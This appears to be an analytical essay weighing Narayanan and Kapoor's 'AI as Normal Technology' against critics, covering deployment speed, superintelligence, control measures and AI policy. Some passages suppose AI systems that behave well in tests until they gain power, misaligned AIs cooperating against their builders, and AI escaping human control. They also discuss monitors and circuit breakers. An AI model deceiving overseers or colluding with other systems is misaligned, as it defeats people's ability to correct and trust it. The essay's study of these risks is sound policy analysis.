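Most test scores measure only the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards memory for legal facts, and a lawyer's work involves more than answering exam questions.

The best evidence for slow deployment comes from uses where mistakes hurt people. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues earlier listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most of these systems use statistical methods that are decades old, and none uses the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

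Safety is a large part of the reason. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognized. This example shows that complex models need careful testing but don't always get it, since many hospitals were using the tool before outside researchers measured how badly it worked.

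Self-driving cars show how safety requirements slow AI progress. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any person after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving software improves through a similar loop, in which better software allows more realistic driving, which produces better data, but this took more than two decades because every round had to be safe enough for real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn by doing. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, and new knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies rightly limit.

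Even where safety matters less, people take a long time to reorganise their work. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. By these figures, workers were about 25% more productive while using it, so the total gain was small mainly because they used it so little.

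Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are assuming AI will resemble these cases. They expect the usual patterns of diffusion to hold "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". That is a sensible place to start, but the history becomes a poorer guide if AI learns to do much of the adapting that people had to do in the past, such as redesigning factories to use electricity.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in the same month as the essay, Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, discussed what would change his mind. The developments they discussed would test the premise much better than another exam score. Cotra asked what would follow if AI trained on games, code and simulations could transfer its skills to messy real tasks, and Narayanan agreed that this would count against the speed limit.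 He said that a general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would be "a big shift", and that evidence of AI companies letting AI lead teams and move large sums of money would substantially change his views.

### Where harm begins

Even if AI changes the economy slowly, danger grows slowly only if harm also depends on AI spreading through society. Narayanan and Kapoor see benefits and risks as "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", and conclude that the speed of research is not directly relevant.

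The forecast requires a single meaning of "deployment" that makes deployment both slow and necessary for harm. If the word covers any use of an AI system, even by the company that built it, then harm requires deployment almost by definition, since a system that nobody runs can hardly hurt anyone. But this kind of deployment can happen in a day. If the word means the spread of AI through hospitals, banks and government offices, there is good evidence that deployment is slow, but no obvious reason why every harm would depend on it.

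Cotra raised a similar problem. Replacing every job with AI takes a long time because the most cautious professions are slow to adopt it, but a first disaster could happen wherever people are least cautious, and regulation does little to slow down those who intend harm. Narayanan addressed the threats one at a time. He thought that defences against cyberattacks were in fairly good shape, but that the world was badly prepared for pandemics even without AI, so governments should spend heavily on preventing them. This is a reasonable answer about misuse, but Cotra worried most that AI companies would use AI almost entirely to build better AI, so that the rest of the world would feel the effects late and suddenly. Narayanan found this unlikely, again relying on the speed limit, because he believes much of the learning has to happen through deployment.

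Cotra also suggested that Narayanan was assuming two things: that defenders will stay ahead of attackers if they strengthen their defences step by step, and that a clear warning will come in time if they don't. "Yes, I have those assumptions," he replied. He expects warnings partly because he thinks progress is continuous by default and partly because researchers can choose to measure it well. He added that without continuity, policy would be in a very bad place, with arguments structured like demands that governments prepare for aliens who might land tomorrow. That is a reason to hope for warnings, but it doesn't make them more likely.

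### Limits on the speed of research

Narayanan and Kapoor devote only a few paragraphs to limits on AI research. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but they doubt that progress is keeping pace. Researchers have often concentrated on popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, on which nearly all of today's AI depends. Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, found that it is harder for new ideas to catch on in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI has this problem, because the transformer has dominated for most of a decade despite its well-known limitations.

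The transformer is an awkward example of slow progress, because capabilities grew quickly while it dominated. Language models became good enough that, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, they can arguably pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to converse well enough to be mistaken for a person. The central idea did not change during that time, so a slow turnover of ideas is weak evidence of slow progress.

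"AI as Normal Technology" also points to a long history of researchers underestimating how much work remained. The organisers of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards machine intelligence in two months. Researchers have since reached many of the goals they set for AI, only to find that the goals meant less than they had thought. This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that one more breakthrough will be enough, but it doesn't establish a minimum time for the remaining work.

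Narayanan and Kapoor concede that recursive self-improvement is "perhaps" possible and could speed up the development of methods without limit. They expect AI to take over research bit by bit, which would make the change smooth but not necessarily slow.

### Power, tools and superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against superintelligence starts by replacing intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today can change the planet's climate because they have knowledge and tools that their distant ancestors, with almost the same biology, lacked. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system's power is what matters, and that people can withhold power from a system no matter how capable it is. Narayanan returned to the theme in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

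Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They describe the danger as a two-step process in which greater capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of control. They want to prevent the first step, while the superintelligence camp doubts that anyone can, so it concentrates on making powerful systems safe.

The comparison with early humans supports this less than it seems to, because early and modern humans are about equally intelligent. It shows what tools add, but not what a large difference in intelligence would add. A comparison between species would be more relevant, and humans are more powerful than chimpanzees largely because they were intelligent enough to invent tools. *ai is not normal technology*, a critique posted on LessWrong in 2026, makes much the same objection.

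Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than such people. The critique calls this "approximately true by construction", because any improvement in AI also improves the team of person and AI. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say, a person with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever move the program suggests. That team is as strong as the program even though the person contributes nothing.

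Cotra described a business version, in which human chief executives hold the title but have to let AI make every decision because their competitors do. Narayanan said that "we're definitely headed for that world" and that he wasn't sure it was a safety risk. He compared doing without AI to running a company without the internet, so he may have meant only that AI advice will become indispensable. He expects the change to take decades and thinks it is too early to ask what happens once AI runs companies completely. But the definition would be met either way, so meeting it doesn't show that people stay in charge.

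Evidence could refute one part of the argument, the prediction that few important tasks are like chess. In his slides, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human ability. In chess the limit is computation, and machines have far more of it. In writing the limit is intrinsic to the task, and in medical research it is missing knowledge, so faster thinking helps less. Narayanan and Kapoor think that chance makes much of the error in forecasting unavoidable and that trained people are already close to the best possible performance. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

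By 2026 there was some evidence on both predictions. According to the critique, the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting and were about 20% behind the best human forecasters, with parity projected for mid-2027. The critique treats the prediction as nearly refuted, but parity would also be expected if people and machines were approaching the same ceiling. Whether AI keeps improving after parity will be a better test. On persuasion, the critique cites an experiment in which GPT-4, using personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. However, changing someone's opinion in a debate is very different from getting them to hurt themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about an earlier test, in which people could lose at most a £20 bonus, which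 went to charity.

Both predictions could be right and AI could still become superintelligent in the sense that matters for catastrophe. If AI far surpasses people at only a few tasks, one of them could still be AI research or breaking into computers. AI could also gain an advantage from numbers and speed. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed analysis of the essay, raises the possibility of millions of copies of an AI that is no better than a top scientist but works at machine speed. Narayanan and Kapoor, who checked a draft of the analysis, reply to the point about speed. They say that few tasks need it, and that when one does, as in a nuclear reactor, people can automate the fast part and keep control of the whole. This works for a reactor because engineers know in advance which part has to be fast.

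### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think that alignment, meaning training the model itself to prevent misalignment, is too brittle to be the main defence. One of their reasons is that harm depends on context. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so an email filter is a better defence than a model that refuses. They expect the same defences to give some protection against AI that misbehaves by itself.

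"AI as Normal Technology" is also sceptical of the other extreme, in which a person approves every action, because people either start approving everything without looking or lose business to a less careful competitor. Many methods from other branches of engineering fall between the two extremes. Companies can audit a system before release and monitor it afterwards, give it access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a limit. They can also use a simpler and more reliable AI to monitor a more capable one.

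This is a strong list for AI of roughly human ability, but it is less clear how much it would help against something much more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that control is much more tractable if they are right that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance. Their argument for control therefore depends on their argument against superintelligence, so evidence against either one also weakens the other.

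Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such controls because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader in safety, while Uber had a weak one and had to sell its self-driving division. Cruise, which had been more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. But crashes are easy to trace to a manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently, because its harms are hard to attribute and regulators were slow. Harm from an autonomous agent that steals money or sabotages research might also be hard to attribute. And if competition can lead companies to drop human approval of every action, it could also lead them to drop monitoring that takes time or money.

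Narayanan and Kapoor begin their answer to fears about autonomous agents with a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the world to make more of them. They reply that nobody would give such a system important work. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down. A system that interprets orders too literally "would fail these earlier tests" long before it could do serious damage.

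The argument works for clumsy systems, but a good record in easy tasks is weak evidence about a deceptive system, which has a reason to behave well until it has enough power. Suppose that out of 100 systems, 79 are sound, 20 are clumsy and one is deceptive, and that tests catch 19 of the clumsy ones but not the deceptive one. Of the 81 systems that pass, one is clumsy and one is deceptive. Testing has cut the share of faulty systems from 21% to about 2.5%, but the share that is deceptive has risen from 1% to about 1.2%.

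Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception and rely on further defences if detection fails. Whether that is enough depends on how good the detection is, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate. Their own examples give some reason for doubt. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers apparently had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. That fault was obvious and the product was low-stakes, but bad systems can also get into high-stakes use, as Epic's tool did.

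The remaining defence is that people will not let AI act alone when the stakes are high. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They recognise "an ever-present temptation" to let AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish, but expect the risks of doing so to act as a natural check. This is a forecast about how managers will weigh convenience against risk, and the evidence for it comes mostly from older machines that were far less able to act on their own.

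### If AI did the research

Some of these limits would remain even if AI took over AI research. Drug trials would still have to wait for patients to respond, and a better model could not read what an organisation has never written down. Firms and courts would still need time to change. Narayanan and Kapoor later gave this as their main reason for worrying little about self-improvement, in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still regard human and organisational change as the main bottleneck.

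Automated research would be less limited by human researchers' habit of crowding around fashionable ideas, though the cost of computing would remain. The gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably might also close quickly. Cotra suggested that this gap comes from one or two missing abilities, such as noticing one's own mistakes and learning from a small amount of data. If automated research supplied those, AI could become more reliable in many uses at once. Narayanan thinks the gap will probably take a long time to close, but agreed that this is "not logically required".

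The methods of control would also still be available, and AI could improve them. But the people using them would be overseeing systems that changed too fast for anyone to study and that might no longer be close in ability to humans assisted by AI. The comparison between AI and people with AI is a definition, so it would hold however fast the research went but would offer no protection.

Most of the limits that would remain apply to AI's interactions with the outside world. Very few apply when an AI company uses its newest model for its own research, where a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time. Most of the evidence for slow deployment is therefore irrelevant to harm that begins in that research.

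### What the essay leaves out, and what a median hides

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that need a deeper analysis, but the subject is hard to separate from their conclusion. They expect no dangerous race between countries, because careless use of AI would mainly cause accidents at home. They compare AI with nuclear power, which produced no arms race, and say nuclear weapons would be the wrong analogy except for military AI. But armed forces have strong reasons to accept risks that fall on others, and secrecy keeps outside experts from testing their systems. The exclusion therefore removes the case where the arguments about markets and regulators are weakest. The forecast may still be right about civilian AI, but a forecast for society as a whole also depends on premise 9.

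"AI as Normal Technology" uses an analogy to defend its second omission, which is any future beyond the one it sketches. People at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. This is a fair point about detailed scenarios, but it doesn't tell us how soon the later world might arrive. The analogy is reassuring only if we have as much time as passed between the first factories and the first power stations.

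The third omission is numerical probability, which a forecast of the median outcome, the middle of the distribution, cannot replace. Suppose AI causes a loss of 2 in 80 out of 100 equally likely futures, and a loss of 100 in the other 20. The median loss is 2 and the average is 21.6. If the 20 bad futures also had a loss of 2, the average would fall to 2 but the median would stay the same. So we can infer from a correct median that worse outcomes have a combined probability of at most one half, but not how much worse they could be.

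At least one forecaster holds such a view. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a conversation between the AI researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of "AI 2027". Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he also gives a probability of about 20% to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Someone who heard only his median would expect gradual change and have little idea that he considers an explosion this likely. Kokotajlo puts the probability above 50%, and the two agreed that the world needs a plan in either case.

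"AI as Normal Technology" describes a whole world instead of a single quantity, so several premises must all hold for its forecast to be right. Suppose five of them each have an 80% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the premises are correlated, and they say in their newsletter that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". Stronger correlation would make their forecast a better median, but it would also make the worst outcomes more likely. In the extreme case, there is an 80% chance that all five premises hold and a 20% chance that they all fail, so that AI improves quickly, surpasses the people using it and escapes their control.

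### Two passages that pull apart

Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's effects on society would be slow however fast research went. They also say that they need not look further ahead because they reject fast takeoff. If the first claim were enough, they would not need to reject fast takeoff, because society would change slowly enough to leave time to look further ahead later.

The statements are consistent if "fast takeoff" means a sudden transformation of society, because slow diffusion is then the reason for rejecting it. But the superintelligence camp uses the term for a jump in capability, and Narayanan seems to use it similarly. He told Cotra that "slow takeoff is core to my thinking" and named the gap between capability and adoption as a separate part of his view, so he apparently relies on both a slow takeoff and that gap.

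The essay gives a real argument against rapid economic effects, even after a jump in capability. Its argument against the jump is much weaker. It consists mainly of doubts about how fast research can go, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that research might speed up without limit. They also mostly assume that companies will keep people in control of autonomous agents. They give reasons why companies should do this and why many would want to, but they treat the result as settled when they answer fears about misalignment.

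Second Thoughts reduces the thesis to "one prediction and one choice". The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI that is general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will keep supervising AI and paying for safety even when it becomes tempting to stop. A forecast that depends on this choice is conditional, though Narayanan and Kapoor also present their view as advice, and it is reasonable to recommend a choice that people may not make. The forecast also depends on there being no jump in AI progress. Narayanan (2026) states that condition openly in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defending the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs.

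## April to August 2025: one policy for two incompatible futures, and the objections to it

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their forecast could be wrong. In the last part of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they ask what governments should do while experts disagree deeply about AI. They don't expect the disagreement to end soon. People who fear a catastrophe have a well-established coalition, and their opponents formed one in 2024, largely during a fight over an AI safety bill in California. The two sides also disagree about how to judge evidence, so new evidence may not bring them together.

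### Why splitting the difference may fail

Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise is unlikely to work, because a defence against one danger can make the other worse. To contain a superintelligence, governments would want few developers and tight central control over them. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people who use AI for their own ends, such as terrorists, hostile states and, most commonly, businesses whose practices increase inequality. They would defend against this by stopping anyone from gaining too much power, which often means making powerful AI more widely available.

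A simple example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose each developer of powerful AI has an independent 5% chance of releasing a system with a serious hidden fault. If one developer supplies everybody, there is a 5% chance that a fault affects everybody at once. If ten developers share the market equally, a fault in one system affects only a tenth of users, and the rest of society can help repair the damage, but the chance that at least one system has a fault rises to 40%. Having ten developers is therefore safer if a fault harms only a system's own users, but much more dangerous if a single faulty system could ruin everybody, as the superintelligence camp fears.

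With three developers, the chance of at least one fault is 14%, and each fault affects a third of users. Having three would disappoint both sides, but it might still be the best choice for a government that takes both dangers seriously. The conflict is a good reason to expect significant drawbacks from compromise, but it doesn't rule out compromise. Some measures don't require one. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of transparency, which helps against either danger.

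### Two tests for a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit analysis here because they think nobody can justify the probabilities it needs. They argue instead that a policy should be acceptable to people with a wide range of values, which means avoiding restrictions on freedom that some of them could reasonably reject. It should also be robust, meaning that it stays helpful, or at least harmless, if its assumptions turn out to be wrong. Lempert and colleagues define robustness less strictly, requiring only that a policy do reasonably well in most futures.

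The test of acceptability rests on the principle from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that controversial beliefs cannot justify limits on freedom. Suppose a government worried about superintelligence can either spend more on defences or require a licence to develop certain models. People who think superintelligence is a fantasy might consider the spending wasteful, but the licence requirement would stop them from doing something they consider harmless. In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the principle to open models, which anyone can download and run. They doubt that a government could persuade people who benefit from such models to give them up because of a speculative future risk.

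They also cite their experience of the California bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars and advocates of progress, many of whom thought the government was exceeding its authority on the basis of premises they didn't share. Their experience is evidence that laws with contested premises meet resistance, but it doesn't settle whether the resistance was reasonable, and the principle depends entirely on reasonableness.

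The AI Futures Project asked whether Narayanan and Kapoor's own concerns would satisfy the principle. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent AI from entrenching discrimination, for example, but people disagree about how much it does so, and rules against it would also limit what companies may do. One can reasonably answer that most people already accept the case against discrimination, and that a modest rule needs less justification than a ban. But then governments would have to weigh how much each rule restricts people against how well they can justify it, and the principle would no longer forbid a whole class of policies.

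Narayanan and Kapoor moved towards this graded view in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They wrote that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it targets harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They added that precaution can sometimes be warranted. Under this view, a government could restrict AI if the evidence of danger were strong enough, so the two camps are again arguing about the evidence.

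### The four groups of measures

Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to be the main strategy. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who compare four ways of governing new technologies. Risk analysis and precaution try to deal with harm before it happens, while liability and resilience deal with it afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two work poorly for AI because people can't identify most of its risks before using it. Liability works better, but it is often unclear who caused a harm, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful work.

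Resilience still requires action in advance. The theft of a powerful model from an AI company is a shock, but it hurts nobody until someone misuses the model. A resilient society tries to keep such shocks from causing harm and to limit any harm that occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures for this into four groups.

| Group | Examples | When it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | In any future |
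| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, international cooperation | In any future |
| Specific defences | Early warning systems, compulsory reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, incentives for defenders to adopt AI | In any future |
| Spreading AI and control over it | Competition, open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, several regulators instead of one | If AI is a normal technology |

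They call the first three groups "no regret" policies, meaning that governments should want them whichever future occurs. They recommend the last group "cautiously" and "for now", even though it might make a superintelligence harder to control, and tell governments to become better prepared to change course if AI develops differently.

The no-regret policies have wide support. The AI Futures Project says that many of the recommendations mirror its own, including transparency rules, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". The LessWrong critique *ai is not normal technology* rejects the thesis but says its policy conclusions may be correct, because an abnormal technology makes it even more important not to slow down one's own defences. The legal scholar Paul Ohm likes the thesis, but in a 2026 review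 for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he complained that the policies rely too much on resilience and do too little about the few investors and companies that profit from AI.

Support from several camps has not been enough to get these policies adopted. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor said they had not yet seen concrete action from the US federal government on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety research, though both camps wanted all three. They blamed a political system with too many veto points. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

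The camps disagree more about research funding. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and they propose a compromise in which more money goes to questions that matter if AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project calls the premise false. It says that at major AI conferences, papers on problems like bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. It also estimates that Microsoft alone has more than 400 people working on problems like bias and fairness, while all companies together have about 125 alignment researchers. These figures are strong evidence against the complaint if it is about AI research as a whole, but they don't address Narayanan and Kapoor's more specific complaint that little is known about how criminals and other attackers use AI.

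### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples are export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open models. They argue that such limits would be nearly impossible to enforce and would make society more fragile.

Many organisations have published their code, data and training methods, and a wealthy state can easily afford to train a leading model. Criminals can ignore a licensing law. A government could monitor the data centres where companies train models, but it would have to monitor more places as training becomes cheaper. The rules would have to become harsher over time to have the same effect.

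Narayanan and Kapoor later compared this with controlling nuclear weapons, which has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even then, it was feasible only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, but advanced chips may be a partial one. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) warns that a conflict over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips and that the United States may come to regret selling them abroad. Narayanan and Kapoor now call chip export controls a "modest intervention" about which reasonable people can disagree, but think they delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most.

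Their argument about fragility begins with the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many people used the same system that one flaw exposed all of them. If a few approved AI models powered most products, a flaw in one could do the same. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would also be badly prepared if someone leaked a model or found a cheaper way to train one. And only employees of the approved companies would have enough access to study the models' safety properly.

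Narayanan and Kapoor think it is better to block attacks at a later stage. A terrorist who gets advice from AI still needs dangerous materials and equipment, which governments can restrict wherever the advice came from. In cybersecurity, defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. They point out that automatic tools have long been far better than unaided people at finding such flaws. Anyone could download many of these tools, but defenders benefited because they had better access to the systems being tested. But they acknowledge that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could for a short time bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

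The AI Futures Project objects that AI is useful for defence only if the defender can trust it. If the attacker's and defender's AIs are both misaligned, they might cooperate against the people who built them. In a footnote, the project grants that defence might be possible if only some systems are misaligned. That would be a reason to have several independently built systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Having several systems would help much less if every developer used similar methods and produced the same fault.

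Narayanan and Kapoor also object to what they call the nonproliferation mindset, which moves control from users to developers and governments. A developer who doesn't trust users might train a model to judge whether each request is malicious, then give it access to people's search histories to improve its judgment. The model would then have more independence and more private data. They argue that such safety measures give AI systems the power that people fear a superintelligence would have. This is a good argument against some ways of designing AI products, but it has little bearing on export controls or limits on model size.

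### Whether anybody supports what they reject

The AI Futures Project argues that the essay attacks a straw man, because almost no safety group, and possibly none, wants to ban open models while leaving AI companies alone. Most proposed laws have made exceptions to protect open projects. The AI Futures Project expects companies to reach dangerous capabilities long before open models do, so it would rather regulate companies or negotiate treaties in which, for instance, the United States and China both slow down. Such limits could reduce both the power of the largest companies and the risk of misalignment, in which case there would be no dilemma.

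This correction matters because a rule that slows down the leading developers doesn't have to favour them over everyone else. But Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of nonproliferation covers more than restrictions on open models. It includes licences and export controls, and the AI Futures Project gives an agreement to keep chips from rogue states as an example of a treaty that it thinks involves fewer trade-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that if open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, limits on companies alone will not keep a dangerous capability scarce for long. A government that wants to keep it scarce will have to restrict open models too, even if it did not intend to at the start. They therefore ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where the restrictions would stop.

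Opinion has also shifted since the AI Futures Project wrote its reply. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* described and rejected a new wave of arguments for restricting open models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that export controls and limited releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and divert money and attention from fixing vulnerable computer systems. The position that Narayanan and Kapoor attacked may have had few supporters in 2025, but it was reasonable to anticipate.

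The AI Futures Project also doubts that spreading AI widely would help governments respond to surprises. It gives the example of a government that wants to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack, which would be easier in a world with a few large banks than in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The example is convincing for responses that require central control. But Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to mean something more like whether society keeps working, and far more people would lose access to their money if one of a few large banks failed than if one of thousands of cryptocurrencies did. Whether central control or resilience matters more depends on whether the surprise is something a government has to stop or something society can survive.

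### Asteroids and nuclear war

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true value may be zero and research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the 2% reflected what astronomers didn't know, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, if an analyst gives a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade, most of the uncertainty is about events that haven't happened yet, and no measurement is likely to remove it.

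They don't say exactly what governments should do about speculative risks. The AI Futures Project took the label "speculative" as advice to neglect those risks. Its first objection was that the distinction between speculative and other risks makes no sense. Estimates of the risk of nuclear war are subjective too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. A forecaster could start from the number of nuclear conflicts in the past 80 years, but that number would stay the same even if Vladimir Putin announced that he was starting a nuclear war. Someone who knew the whole future would put any risk, speculative or nuclear, at 0% or 100%.

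Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of this. They had already written in 2024 that the lack of similar past cases is "a matter of degree, not kind". The difference in degree is large. In the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction risk, the highest was 48 times the lowest, compared with 2.5 times for nuclear war on Metaculus. More importantly, their definition doesn't depend on how much forecasters disagree. No discovery could reduce the risk of nuclear war to zero while countries keep nuclear weapons, but researchers might discover that AI systems trained in a certain way never develop dangerous goals.

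The asteroid is still a poor comparison, for a different reason. Its path didn't depend on anyone's decisions, whereas people could make AI safe or dangerous by how they build and use it. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that human and political choices make radically different futures possible. If they are right, much of the uncertainty about misalignment, like that about nuclear war, is about what people will choose.

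Where the distinction does hold, it is a reason to do research first, as long as the results come in time. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 100 if it is. A precaution that costs 5 would prevent the loss. Without further information, the precaution is worth taking, because the expected loss is 10. Now suppose a study that costs 1 would show for certain whether the danger is real. If the study always finishes in time, the expected cost of waiting for it is 1 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.5, compared with 5 for taking the precaution immediately. If the study has a probability q of finishing too late, the expected cost is 1.5 + 9.5q, so waiting is better only when q is below about 37%.

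So it can be reasonable to treat a speculative risk differently from nuclear war, but only if we study it urgently. When YR4 had a 2% chance of impact, it would have been absurd to stop watching it. Narayanan and Kapoor do ask for more research and early warning systems, so their programme is better than the neglect that the AI Futures Project attributes to them. But they also need a reason to think that research will settle the question before the danger arrives.

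The AI Futures Project adds that the essay's own social risks would fail the same test. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will erode social trust, damage democracy and increase inequality, but nobody has a precise model of these effects, and AI could improve social trust instead. Their best answer is that such harms have precedents. The Industrial Revolution brought exploitation and terrible working conditions, and people have blamed social media for many problems. But they describe the research on social media as "inconclusive and contested". The precedents make these risks more plausible than catastrophic misalignment, so it is reasonable to give them more attention, but not to class them as real and misalignment as speculative.

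### The comparison with COVID-19

The AI Futures Project's second objection is that even a coherent distinction would lead to terrible mistakes. The project quotes economist Tyler Cowen's column of 3 March 2020 on two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" saw how quickly the virus had spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought the very bad scenarios were unlikely because the world is hard to model and usually changes slowly. Cowen didn't know who was right, though he was becoming more worried.

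Relying on base rates is sensible and works most of the time, but it means waiting for proof, which is very harmful when a threat grows exponentially. If infections double every three days, a government that waits 30 days will face about 1,000 times as many. The AI Futures Project recalls that people said there was "no evidence" of a coming pandemic because the prediction required assumptions. It thinks governments should have acted on their best guess, and accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of suggesting that someone who is uncertain enough about a danger should act as if it didn't exist.

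One objection is that COVID-19 is a single case, and many scares come to nothing. The AI Futures Project mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910 and says it only wants people to use the best available methods for making decisions under uncertainty. There was also more evidence in March 2020, when doctors were counting cases every day and earlier pandemics had shown what a new virus can do. People disagree about whether a similar process of growth is under way in AI research, so the comparison can't settle that question.

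Narayanan and Kapoor don't advise governments to treat AI as safe, which is the best defence of their essay. They agree that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics, and would welcome it if fear of AI led them to spend more. A government that took COVID-19 seriously in early 2020 could have built resilience by buying tests and protective equipment, or it could have closed its borders, which would have been closer to nonproliferation. The pandemic is a strong argument for acting before there is proof, but it doesn't show whether resilience or nonproliferation is the better policy for AI.

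### Whether to prepare early

The AI Futures Project also objects to waiting, even if a crisis is 50 to 100 years away, the gap implied by the essay's analogy with the Industrial Revolution. It points to climate change, the US federal debt, antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and housing shortages in large cities as problems that would have been easier to deal with decades ago. It accepts that distant dangers are harder to foresee and prevent, but thinks basic precautions are still worthwhile for a disaster that might happen within our children's lifetimes.

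Ohm states the best reply more clearly than the essay does. He reads the essay as saying that laws written now to prevent catastrophe from superintelligence would aim at "the wrong targets and solve the wrong problems". Writing electrical safety rules in 1780 would have been wasted effort. In most of the AI Futures Project's examples, by contrast, people could understand the problem while it was still small. A government that borrows money, for example, knows that somebody will have to repay it.

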